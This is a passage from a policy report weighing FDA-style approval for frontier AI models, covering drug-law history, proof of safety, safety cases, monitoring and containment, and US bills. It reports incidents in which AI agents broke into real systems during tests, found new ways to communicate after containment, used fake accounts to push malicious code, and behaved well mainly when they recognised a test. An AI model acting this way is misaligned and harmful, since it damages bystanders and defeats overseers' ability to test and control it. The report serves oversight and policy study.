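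A bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress for five years. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), its drafters had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, but Congress did not pass it until after the disaster. President Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938, and companies then had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The reform came quickly after the deaths largely because the bill already existed.

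The 1938 act still let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. A German company had sold thalidomide since 1957 as a sleeping pill and a remedy for morning sickness, and in 1960 the application to sell it in the United States under this rule reached Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer in her first month in the job. Kelsey knew of reports of neurological side effects and thought the company's safety evidence inadequate, so she refused to let the application through, despite dozens of visits from the American licensee. In 1961 reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe. The drug harmed at least 10,000 children, according to Javorsky in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*.

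Kelsey held thalidomide back because the company had not shown that it was safe, not because she knew it caused birth defects. If the law had required the FDA to prove that the drug was dangerous, American pharmacies would probably have been selling it by the time anyone found out. The episode is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on the maker. In 1962 Congress strengthened the law by requiring companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, report its adverse effects and obtain informed consent from people in trials. It also required the FDA to approve each drug expressly, whereas previously a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not object.

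### Proof, burden and acceptable risk

Saying that a company must "prove" its product safe conflates three issues. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if there isn't enough. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. Acceptable risk is how much danger may remain even when the evidence is good.

No drug maker proves that a drug is harmless. Suppose a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it completely:

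(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

As a rule of thumb, if *n* people take a drug and none suffers a certain harm, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 people, that limit is about one in 1,000. Regulators accept this because they weigh the remaining risk against the benefit to patients and keep monitoring the drug after it goes on sale.

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose a standard for AI based on acceptable risk. A regulator would list the large-scale dangers and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to present evidence that their activities stay below it. The paper's maximums, given only as illustrations, are one in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for widespread loss of control, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The proposal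 is modeled more on nuclear regulation than on drug regulation. In the United States, reactor designers must show that damage to the core is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

A risk limit of one in 100,000 must specify what it applies to. If it applied to each model, and companies released 30 models a year that only just met it, the combined risk would be about one in 3,300 a year. Such a low risk of disaster is also much harder to demonstrate than the risk of a drug's side effects. By the rule of thumb above, developers would need some 300,000 independent trials without a disaster to support that figure, and they cannot repeat a model's release to the world under independent conditions. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents by combining the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable list of parts, so their estimates would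 depend heavily on expert judgement.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Experts might run every available test and still be unable to say whether a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a million or one in 1,000. If the limit is one in 100,000, the company may sell the model when the government has to prove that the risk is higher, but not when the company has to prove that it is lower. If no available evidence could meet the standard, an approval regime would amount to a ban, so much depends on what evidence developers can offer, which the next section covers.

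### The argument for AI

The case for treating AI developers like drug makers has five premises:

1. The product can kill people on a large scale.
2. The maker knows more about it than anyone else, or can most easily find out.
3. Buyers and bystanders cannot judge the danger for themselves.
4. By the time harm appears after release, it is too late to prevent much of it.
5. Companies can test for safety at a bearable cost.

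Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that developers should have to show that their systems won't cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, recommends a compulsory approval stage for the most capable general models, with the burden of proof on the developer. Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, wants an agency with the power to audit developers as the FDA audits drug factories.

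Others are more doubtful about the comparison. The AI Now Institute, an American research institute that favours strong regulation of the industry, found in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that parts of the FDA's approach would transfer to AI much more easily than others. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and his co-author Ezell think that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, though they don't regard the obstacles as permanent.

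### Who can judge the danger, and when

The danger from AI is less well established than the danger from medicines was in 1938, when Congress knew of more than 100 deaths. The Ada Lovelace Institute judges that general-purpose models may pose risks as severe as those of the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, or worse, but it also says the exact risks are not fully clear. Most drug candidates fail in trials, whereas most AI models released so far have caused no disaster. This supports requiring developers to prove safety only for a few very capable models, selected by compute or measured abilities.

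In another respect, the case for requiring approval is stronger for AI than for drugs. A drug's side effects fall mainly on people who chose to take it and hope to benefit. The victims of a biological attack or large cyberattack may never have used the model involved, so a warning label would not help them.

AI companies know much more than outsiders about how they trained their models, what their tests found and what has gone wrong. But they may not know enough. Companies have discovered abilities in their own models after release, and a hospital or bank that builds a product on a model may know more than the developer about how people use it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such customers often lack the expertise and access to test the model properly. The developer is still usually the best party to bear the burden of proof, because it has the weights, chips and staff to find out more.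 The FDA helped create a field of expertise about how drugs work by making drug companies investigate and document their products. The AI Now Institute regards this as one of the agency's main achievements.

The premise about buyers and bystanders is the strongest of the five. A patient has a doctor with a duty to act in the patient's interest, and an insurer that may refuse to pay for a dubious treatment. AI Now describes these as a second check when official review has been too lax. AI has almost no similar safeguards. Its users are often employers, banks or police forces, and the people affected may not know it was used on them. An AI regulator would therefore have less help than the FDA in catching its own mistakes.

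Whether it is too late to act once a model causes harm depends on how the company released it. The 1937 inspectors recovered more than 97 per cent of the elixir but could not save the people who had drunk the rest. A company can withdraw a hosted model much faster than inspectors could collect the elixir, but it can't recall published weights. A strict approval rule is therefore easiest to justify for models with public weights, and for harms that a hosted model could cause before anyone noticed.

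### Why a drug is easier to test

A drug has a stated use and dose, and its makers know roughly who will take it. Every pill contains the same molecule. A general-purpose AI model has no stated use, and the same system may write a poem, advise a patient and search for flaws in a bank's software within a minute. People also modify models after release, by training them further or connecting them to new tools, and each change can alter the risk.

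Drug regulators also know which harms to test for. Doctors have studied liver damage for generations, can measure it in the blood, and can count how many patients suffer it. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) explains that drug safety statistics depend on this ability to list and count harms, which medicine took a century or more to develop. AI may involve what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. Some harms may not be on the list at all. Banking regulators had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

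AI models are constantly modified, so a regulator would have to decide which versions count as new products. If every modified version counts, the regulator will have far too many to examine and will miss dangerous ones, but if only the original counts, a company or a stranger can make a harmless model dangerous after it has passed. The FDA's rules for medical software, which also changes after approval, offer a partial answer. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a company can agree with the agency in advance on the kinds of update it may make without a new approval, but it must apply again for a new use. An AI developer could likewise list its planned updates and the tests that each must pass. That would work reasonably well for models that stay on the company's own computers, but it would do nothing about changes that other people make to published weights.

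Because of these difficulties, the AI Now Institute (2024) concludes that the FDA's approach suits finished applications best and may face intractable problems when applied to general models. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays has a clear task, a known group of patients and right answers to compare it with. But no developer would submit a model for approval as a tool for helping terrorists make a virus, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not a finished application. Approving applications would deal well with biased or inaccurate products but would miss most of the dangers that led lawmakers to regulate frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes reviewing both, with one approval stage for the general model and another for uses in critical or high-risk areas.

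A regulator must also be able to see the tests. Drug companies register their trials and agree with the FDA beforehand on what they will measure, which makes it harder to run many trials and report only those with favorable results. AI developers mostly test in private. Requiring them to register tests in advance would be one of the easier parts of drug regulation to copy.

The cost of testing is uncertain because nobody has yet designed the full set of tests. At the chip prices assumed earlier, Hinton's billion dollars is nearly six times the cost of the computation for a model at the 10^26 threshold, and slightly more than the computation cost of the largest known training run. The delay would be a worse problem. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, according to Amodei, and AI companies would release several generations of models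 in that time. But drug trials are slow mainly because diseases and side effects take time to develop in human bodies, whereas a developer can test thousands of copies of a model at once. A 60-day review would take up about a sixth of the first year in which a company could have sold a model. Developers could accept that delay for a few very capable models, but a review lasting years would in practice prevent their release.

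### What would count as efficacy

Drug makers have to show that a drug works, partly so that regulators can judge how much risk is worth accepting. Regulators may approve a cancer drug that makes patients very ill, but they would refuse a headache pill with the same side effects. A regulator that measured only the dangers of an AI model could not weigh them against its benefits.

The AI Now Institute thinks AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected this question. It wants developers to explain what problem a system addresses and how it benefits society, not just investors. It acknowledges that companies seldom make specific, testable claims about general-purpose systems. A regulator could ask for evidence of benefit one use at a time, as it would for the X-ray program. It could also compare a new model with those already on sale and ask what useful and dangerous abilities the new one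 adds.

Governments could arguably let customers judge whether an AI model is useful. A patient who recovers after taking a pill cannot tell whether the pill was responsible, and only a controlled trial can settle it, but a programmer can usually see whether software written by a model runs. AI customers can be fooled too, especially where errors are hard to spot, but they have less need for a government to tell them whether a general model is useful.

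For the gravest risks, efficacy may not matter much. Wasil and colleagues would set fixed limits in advance, as nuclear regulators do, instead of weighing each model's dangers against its benefits. Fixed limits are simpler to administer and harder for an enthusiastic company to argue its way around. But someone still has to consider the benefits when setting the limits, since allowing no risk would rule out every model.

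### Before training or before sale

An unreleased AI model can do harm, whereas a drug that fails its trials endangers hardly anyone because it goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should apply to large training runs, to some later modifications, or to the operation of the data centres where companies train and store such models.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, an approval stage works best after a risk can be identified but before it can spread. For frontier AI, the start of training is too early, and the point of sale may be too late. The institute recommends that developers notify the regulator of large training runs and seek approval before putting the model on the market. These requirements leave the months in between largely uncovered.

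AI developers could also need permission in stages, as drug makers do. A drug maker first needs permission before human trials, years before any sale, and this requires less evidence than the final approval. The nearest equivalent to human trials in AI would be the first time a model can affect anything outside a sealed test system, for instance when staff begin using it for ordinary work or when it gets access to the internet. The developer would need early test results and good security at that point, and fuller evidence before selling the model.

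This earlier permission would also have to cover dangerous tests. OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated from the internet when they broke into Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only once the company chose to connect them would not have covered that test. A drug company has to show that it can run a trial responsibly before the trial starts. A rule could likewise require an AI developer to show that its isolation works before it tests a model's ability to attack computers.

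### What drug approval costs

The most forceful criticism of the analogy is that delays in drug approval have killed people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in response to Hassett's remarks, gives the example of beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart conditions. The FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to beta blockers, and broader estimates of tens of thousands of deaths a decade from FDA delays.

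These figures are rough. The essay estimates that all delays together caused tens of thousands of deaths in a decade, but thousands of deaths a year from delays to one class of drugs would reach that total alone. The totals also leave out the people the FDA saved by keeping dangerous or useless drugs off the market, who are also hard to count. But regulators do have a reason to be too cautious. Officials get the blame when a drug they approved injures people, while the patients who die waiting for a good drug are an "invisible graveyard" that rarely makes the news. An AI regulator would have the same reason for excessive caution.

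Requiring approval may also have made drug development less efficient. Javorsky, who supports an FDA for AI, reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of about 80 between 1950 and 2010. Regulation is only one possible cause; another is that researchers probably found the easiest drugs first. Amodei, who also wants binding rules for AI, worries that drug regulators will be too slow to handle the treatments AI helps discover.

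How much of this would apply to AI depends on what people can use while they wait. Some patients waiting for a new drug have no treatment, but people waiting for a new AI model can normally keep using the previous one, so they miss only the improvement. That improvement could still be large. The essay points out that AI can help doctors read scans and companies find flaws in their software, and delaying such a model could lead to deaths or leave networks exposed. A regulator could reduce these losses by giving hospitals and security teams supervised early access, much as seriously ill patients can sometimes get experimental drugs. The essay also objects that requiring approval would restrict speech, which is covered in the later section on legal obstacles.

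Large firms could afford approval more easily than small ones. Javorsky says the expense of drug regulation shuts out many small and medium-sized companies, which then depend on big ones to buy or finance them. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that AI approval could likewise favour existing large companies, and suggests lighter requirements and practical help for small ones. A high compute threshold would already exempt most start-ups, and a firm that built a product on an approved model might not need to repeat the tests. Approval would be harder for developers who publish their models' weights, because they would have to answer for modifications they can't control.

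Approval can also be too lenient. In 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered whether a study supported the effectiveness of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. None of its 11 voting members said yes, yet the agency approved the drug the following year. The FDA also struggles to make companies complete the studies they promise at approval. Of 85 studies that companies promised when the agency approved new drugs in 2008, they had completed 26 by 2013, according to figures that Carpenter and Ezell cite. An AI regulator that allowed a model's early release in exchange for later research might wait a long time for it.

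### Whether aviation fits better

Amodei mentions cars, aeroplanes and drugs as comparable dangers, but bases his proposed AI regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. He proposes that qualified outsiders test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release.

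Aviation regulation avoids some of the problems of drug regulation. The FAA doesn't judge whether a new airliner is needed, so the problem of proving efficacy hardly arises. It relies on engineering analysis and tests of the aircraft instead of years of trials on passengers, and it reviews changes to a design without treating every modified aircraft as a new design. Excessive caution is also less controversial, because delaying an airliner costs money but, unlike delaying a drug, rarely denies anyone life-saving treatment. AI falls somewhere between the two, because the same model may be used both to book holidays and to help diagnose cancer.

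Yet engineers understand why an aeroplane stays up and can calculate the load at which a wing will break. AI developers can't predict their models' behaviour in that way. Aviation also became safe partly by learning from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. An AI regulator could not wait to learn from an attack with an engineered virus, which might kill far more. The FAA has also had failures. It let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Amodei would let either a government agency or authorised private organisations run the tests, so his proposal would need strong protection against evaluators who depend on the companies they examine.

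Carpenter suggests building up to approval in stages. A government could begin with registration and reports of harmful incidents, find out which dangers it can measure, and add compulsory tests and a veto as its methods improve. A regulator that learned first would make fewer expensive mistakes, and the FDA developed in roughly this way. But that process took the FDA most of a century, and 24 years passed between the law that followed the elixir and the one that followed thalidomide. In October, Hinton guessed that AI might be only a year or two from a much worse situation, though he called this speculation.

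## What evidence of safety a developer can give today

If a regulator asked for proof that a model was safe, a developer could offer mostly test results. Developers run thousands of trials on a model before release. How much a record without failures shows about safety depends on the number of trials and on whether the model behaves in use as it does in tests.

### What a clean record establishes

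Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, so that one result gives no information about the next. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that testers can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The same rule of thumb gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 for a drug trial with 3,000 people. Drug regulators often accept a limit like that, but a popular AI model may handle a million requests a day. After 3,000 clean trials, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million clean trials.

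The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure, that the trials are independent, and that they resemble real use. The limit rises quickly when one of these assumptions is wrong.

| 3,000 clean trials, if... | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| all the assumptions hold | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| testers notice only half of all failures | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
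| the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| the trials are 100 scenarios, each reworded 30 times, and rewording never changes the result | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |

A developer can miss failures when it searches its own records. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in each run) and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident there in August while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further case as serious. The second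 search is much stronger evidence than the first, although it relies on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude.

### Models that recognise tests

This kind of evidence is weakest for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because if it recognises every test, no number of trials will reveal the problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour that the developer did not intend. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

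A later case shows how hard such results are to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

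Nine failures in 43 runs are enough to show a serious problem. The true failure rate under those conditions was probably between 11 and 35 per cent. But 43 runs without a failure would have been only weak evidence of safety, since the rate could still have been 7 per cent. Newer models did behave better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the test. Improved training would mean the newer models are safer, but if they behaved better because they knew they were being tested, the results are almost no evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

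AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. That protects bystanders, but a sealed test is probably easier for a model to recognise, which is the dilemma Cohen and colleagues described in 2024. Models also mistake the real world for a test. In the four earlier incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but it was online. A model that makes this mistake may do damage it would otherwise avoid, so developers can't solve the problem by persuading models that everything is a test.

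### Safety cases

Test results need an argument to connect them to a conclusion about safety. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of that claim, the reasons it follows from certain facts, and evidence for those facts.

A developer might claim that a model running on its research cluster cannot copy its own weights to an outside computer before staff stop it. If the weights fill one terabyte and the cluster's only outside connection carries at most one megabyte a second, copying them would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to 2.9 days. The claim would then hold if staff can detect and stop the transfer within, say, one day. The evidence would include measurements of the connection and the results of unannounced drills, all of which an inspector could check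 without understanding how the model works internally. The weak point is the assumption that there is only one connection, since OpenAI's agents found a new way to communicate after staff closed the first.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments AI developers can make for safety into types. The three that matter most today are that the model is incapable of causing a given harm, that safeguards would contain it even if it tried, and that it can be trusted not to try. Developers normally combine them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its section on misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies in a model that its developer did not intend. These claims fit the three types fairly well.

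| Type of argument | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| The model is incapable | The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly |
| Safeguards contain it | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known misalignment, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations; they are only "somewhat likely" to do so if hidden misalignment is pervasive |
| The model can be trusted | Known misalignment would do little harm; severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely; the expected harm from misalignment limited to certain situations is low; so is the risk that someone misaligned a model deliberately |
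| Supports all three | Anthropic has considered the right threats |

Layers of this kind can give a false sense of security. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a model is misaligned, the same chance that it could cause a catastrophe, and the same chance that the safeguards fail. If the three are independent, the combined risk is one in 1,000. But a model clever enough to cause a catastrophe may also be clever enough to get past the safeguards. If it always is, the safeguards add nothing and the risk is one in 100.

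Incapability is the easiest of the three to support with today's evidence. As with tripwires, testers can reason that a model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task would also fail the real one. The model's intentions then matter less, although testers still have to rule out that it failed on purpose. The argument weakens as models improve, because testers can no longer put an upper limit on the ability of a model that passes the easy version. This is already happening at Anthropic, whose best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research no longer distinguish between strong models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. The company kept its rating of that risk at "low", but with less confidence.

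Developers will have to rely more on containment as the incapability argument weakens. They can test containment by attacking their own safeguards and measuring how often they hold, but safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The same commentary reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, that it used against chemical and biological misuse. The case for trust is the hardest to make, since a deceptive model would behave well in tests, just as a trustworthy one would.

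### METR's review of Anthropic's case

The most informative outside check on such a case is METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's eight claims. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but did not alter its conclusions.

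METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models low as of July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

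Someone can believe that a risk is low and also that the developer has not shown it to be low. The difference matters once a law assigns the burden of proof. METR's findings would give a government no grounds to act if it had to show that the July models were dangerous, but they might be enough for it to refuse permission if Anthropic had to show that the models were safe. METR's main reason for believing the risk is low also won't hold for long, because the next model will be more capable.

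Anthropic's assessments of its models have become less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" for models deployed as of summer 2025. METR accepted a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, but added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Such use is reasonable evidence about a released model, but a regulator who has to decide before release won't have it. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

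Outside reviewers can assess risk better when a company gives them more access, but the public may not benefit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR disclosed in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern, but readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning as a result.

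### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

OpenAI wants developers to make this kind of argument during training as well as before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it published the guidelines during that pause.

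The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. By November it had introduced safety cases into its procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to search continually for ways out of the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

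Most of this evidence supports a containment argument, and some of it is easy to check. An inspector could order a stop and time the response. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In the Hugging Face incident, the alarm came 11 days after the agents found a new way to communicate, so a faster stop would have made almost no difference. It would be more useful to measure how long monitors take to notice misconduct that testers have planted. Continual attacks by OpenAI's own models are good evidence against ordinary weaknesses, provided those models are really trying, since a misaligned model might find a way out and not report it.

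### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. In principle, it might reveal that a model is behaving well only because it thinks it is being tested, which behavioural tests cannot do. *Affirmative safety* proposed a way to check whether interpretability tools work. Researchers would train some models to always follow instructions and others to do so only when they infer that someone is paying attention. Testers would then have to tell the two kinds apart in cases where their outputs are identical. With 100 models and an unknown number of deceptive ones, the testers would be unlikely to do well by guessing.

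A tool that passed would have a measured error rate, which most arguments for trusting a model lack. But that rate would apply only to deception that researchers had planted, and deception that arose by accident in training might look different inside the model.

When Wasil and colleagues made this proposal in 2024, they knew of no result from mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of a network's inner workings, that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Researchers had by then found patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and *Affirmative safety* suggested extending this work to concepts such as "bioweapons" or "fraud". Monitoring for such concepts would give a developer one more chance to catch a problem. But unless the monitoring tool has passed a test like the one above, finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

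### What a regulator could ask for now

A regulator could reasonably require a bounded safety case covering a named version of a model in a stated use, with stated tools and safeguards. The developer would say which type of argument it relies on for each danger. For tests, it would report the number of distinct scenarios, the share of planted failures that the graders caught, and how often the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. For safeguards, it would report the results of attacks and drills. The case would also list the events that would make it invalid, such as a top score on a test meant to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, new access to the internet, or the discovery that a safeguard had not been working.

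Some of this could start quickly. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) considers disclosure the easiest part to set up, because companies' published reports and existing laws already provide templates. She recommends specifying what each report must contain and filing a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, who could check whether the public version is complete. METR's experience with Anthropic's monitoring examples is a good argument for requiring the confidential version. Comparing companies is also feasible, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents working inside them.

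Other parts will take longer. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control and that there are hardly any qualified auditors. She suggests that government staff could do the assessments, since the United States has only about five frontier developers. OpenAI has begun to let outside assessors onto its premises (discussed in a later section).

A regulator should not ask for a measured probability where nobody can measure one. A developer that estimates the probability of a catastrophe should have to label the estimate as expert judgement. The regulator could base its permission on the parts of the developer's safety case that it can check. For example, if there is good evidence that the developer can contain the model but weak evidence that the model can be trusted, the regulator could let the developer's staff use it on a sealed network and refuse a public release.

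## Bills that would let a government approve, correct or stop a model

A regulator that finds a safety case weak can block the model's release only if a law allows it to. No American statute was written to give officials that power over AI models, so the Commerce Department used export controls to act against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Several bills in Congress would give officials such a power, and Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal that month. The bills and proposals all discuss oversight and evaluation, but the powers they describe are very different.

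### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | What the authority may do | What the developer may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Require reports, and penalise missing or false ones | Carry on |
| Outside audit | Have an independent party inspect the developer | Carry on |
| Corrective order | Order the developer to fix a named fault | Carry on while fixing it, unless the order forbids this |
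| Emergency stop | Halt training, use or release for a limited time because of an urgent danger | Nothing that the order covers |
| Approval before release | Keep a model off the market until it consents | Train and test the model |
| Licence before training | Forbid a training run until it consents | Nothing above the threshold |

An emergency stop lets the developer proceed until an official finds a danger. If the law requires approval, the developer must wait until an official is satisfied, so it cannot proceed while the evidence is unclear. A veto before release lies between the two. Officials examine the model first and can forbid its release, but if they do nothing, the developer may go ahead. The American drug law of 1938 worked this way.

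None of the proposals below would require a licence before training. A power's effect also depends on when officials may use it. A modest power that covers every serious fault could change companies' behaviour more than a drastic one that applies only when a catastrophe is imminent.

### A veto over releases: S.5616

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) is the bill closest to drug approval. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it in December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, could be used by people in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or hacking.

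S.5616 would also have regulated hardware. Owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second, the threshold in the 2023 executive order, would have had to tell the office where each site was and who owned it, but not what was being trained there. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have had to identify their foreign customers.

Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office. The baseline was a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without such a model. After receiving the results, the office could open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days. It could prohibit the release if the developer had not sufficiently reduced those risks. The developer could then ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a 90-day limit. Anyone who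 knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

S.5616 banned the release of a model that the office had prohibited, but it did not clearly require developers to wait while the office decided. The Secretary could have added a waiting period by regulation. Without one, the bill would have been weaker than the 1938 drug law, which made companies wait for a fixed time. The office also had no express power to recall a model after release, and its veto did not cover a company's internal use of its own model.

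The bill's largest omission, for this report's subject, is loss of control. The office could require tests only for dangers involving weapons and hacking, and could prohibit a release only on those grounds. This made the tests easier to design, because researchers can measure those dangers by comparing what people achieve with and without a model, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after Romney introduced it.

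### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The programme would study loss of control as well as misuse. Developers would have to take part. On request, they would hand over material that could include code, model weights and training data, according to a summary of the same name on PolicySoup, a bill-tracking site.

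A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which was the maximum in S.5616.

A company would therefore have to cooperate fully with the tests, but it could then release its model even if the model had performed alarmingly. The department's main response would be a yearly recommendation to Congress on how to oversee advanced AI. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argued that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers but would work as regulation in practice, because of the compulsory disclosures and the fines. Among the six powers, the testing counts as an outside audit, carried out by the government itself with unusually deep access. That access increases the risk of theft, since every copy of the weights in a government laboratory is another copy that could be stolen.

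LegisLetter records no progress since the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It began as the frontier-model provisions of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft they released in early June 2026 that also covered jobs, fraud, research and cybersecurity. They introduced the separate bill with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act appeared the same day.

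The sponsors changed the draft a great deal in seven weeks. The table compares the draft, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, with the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
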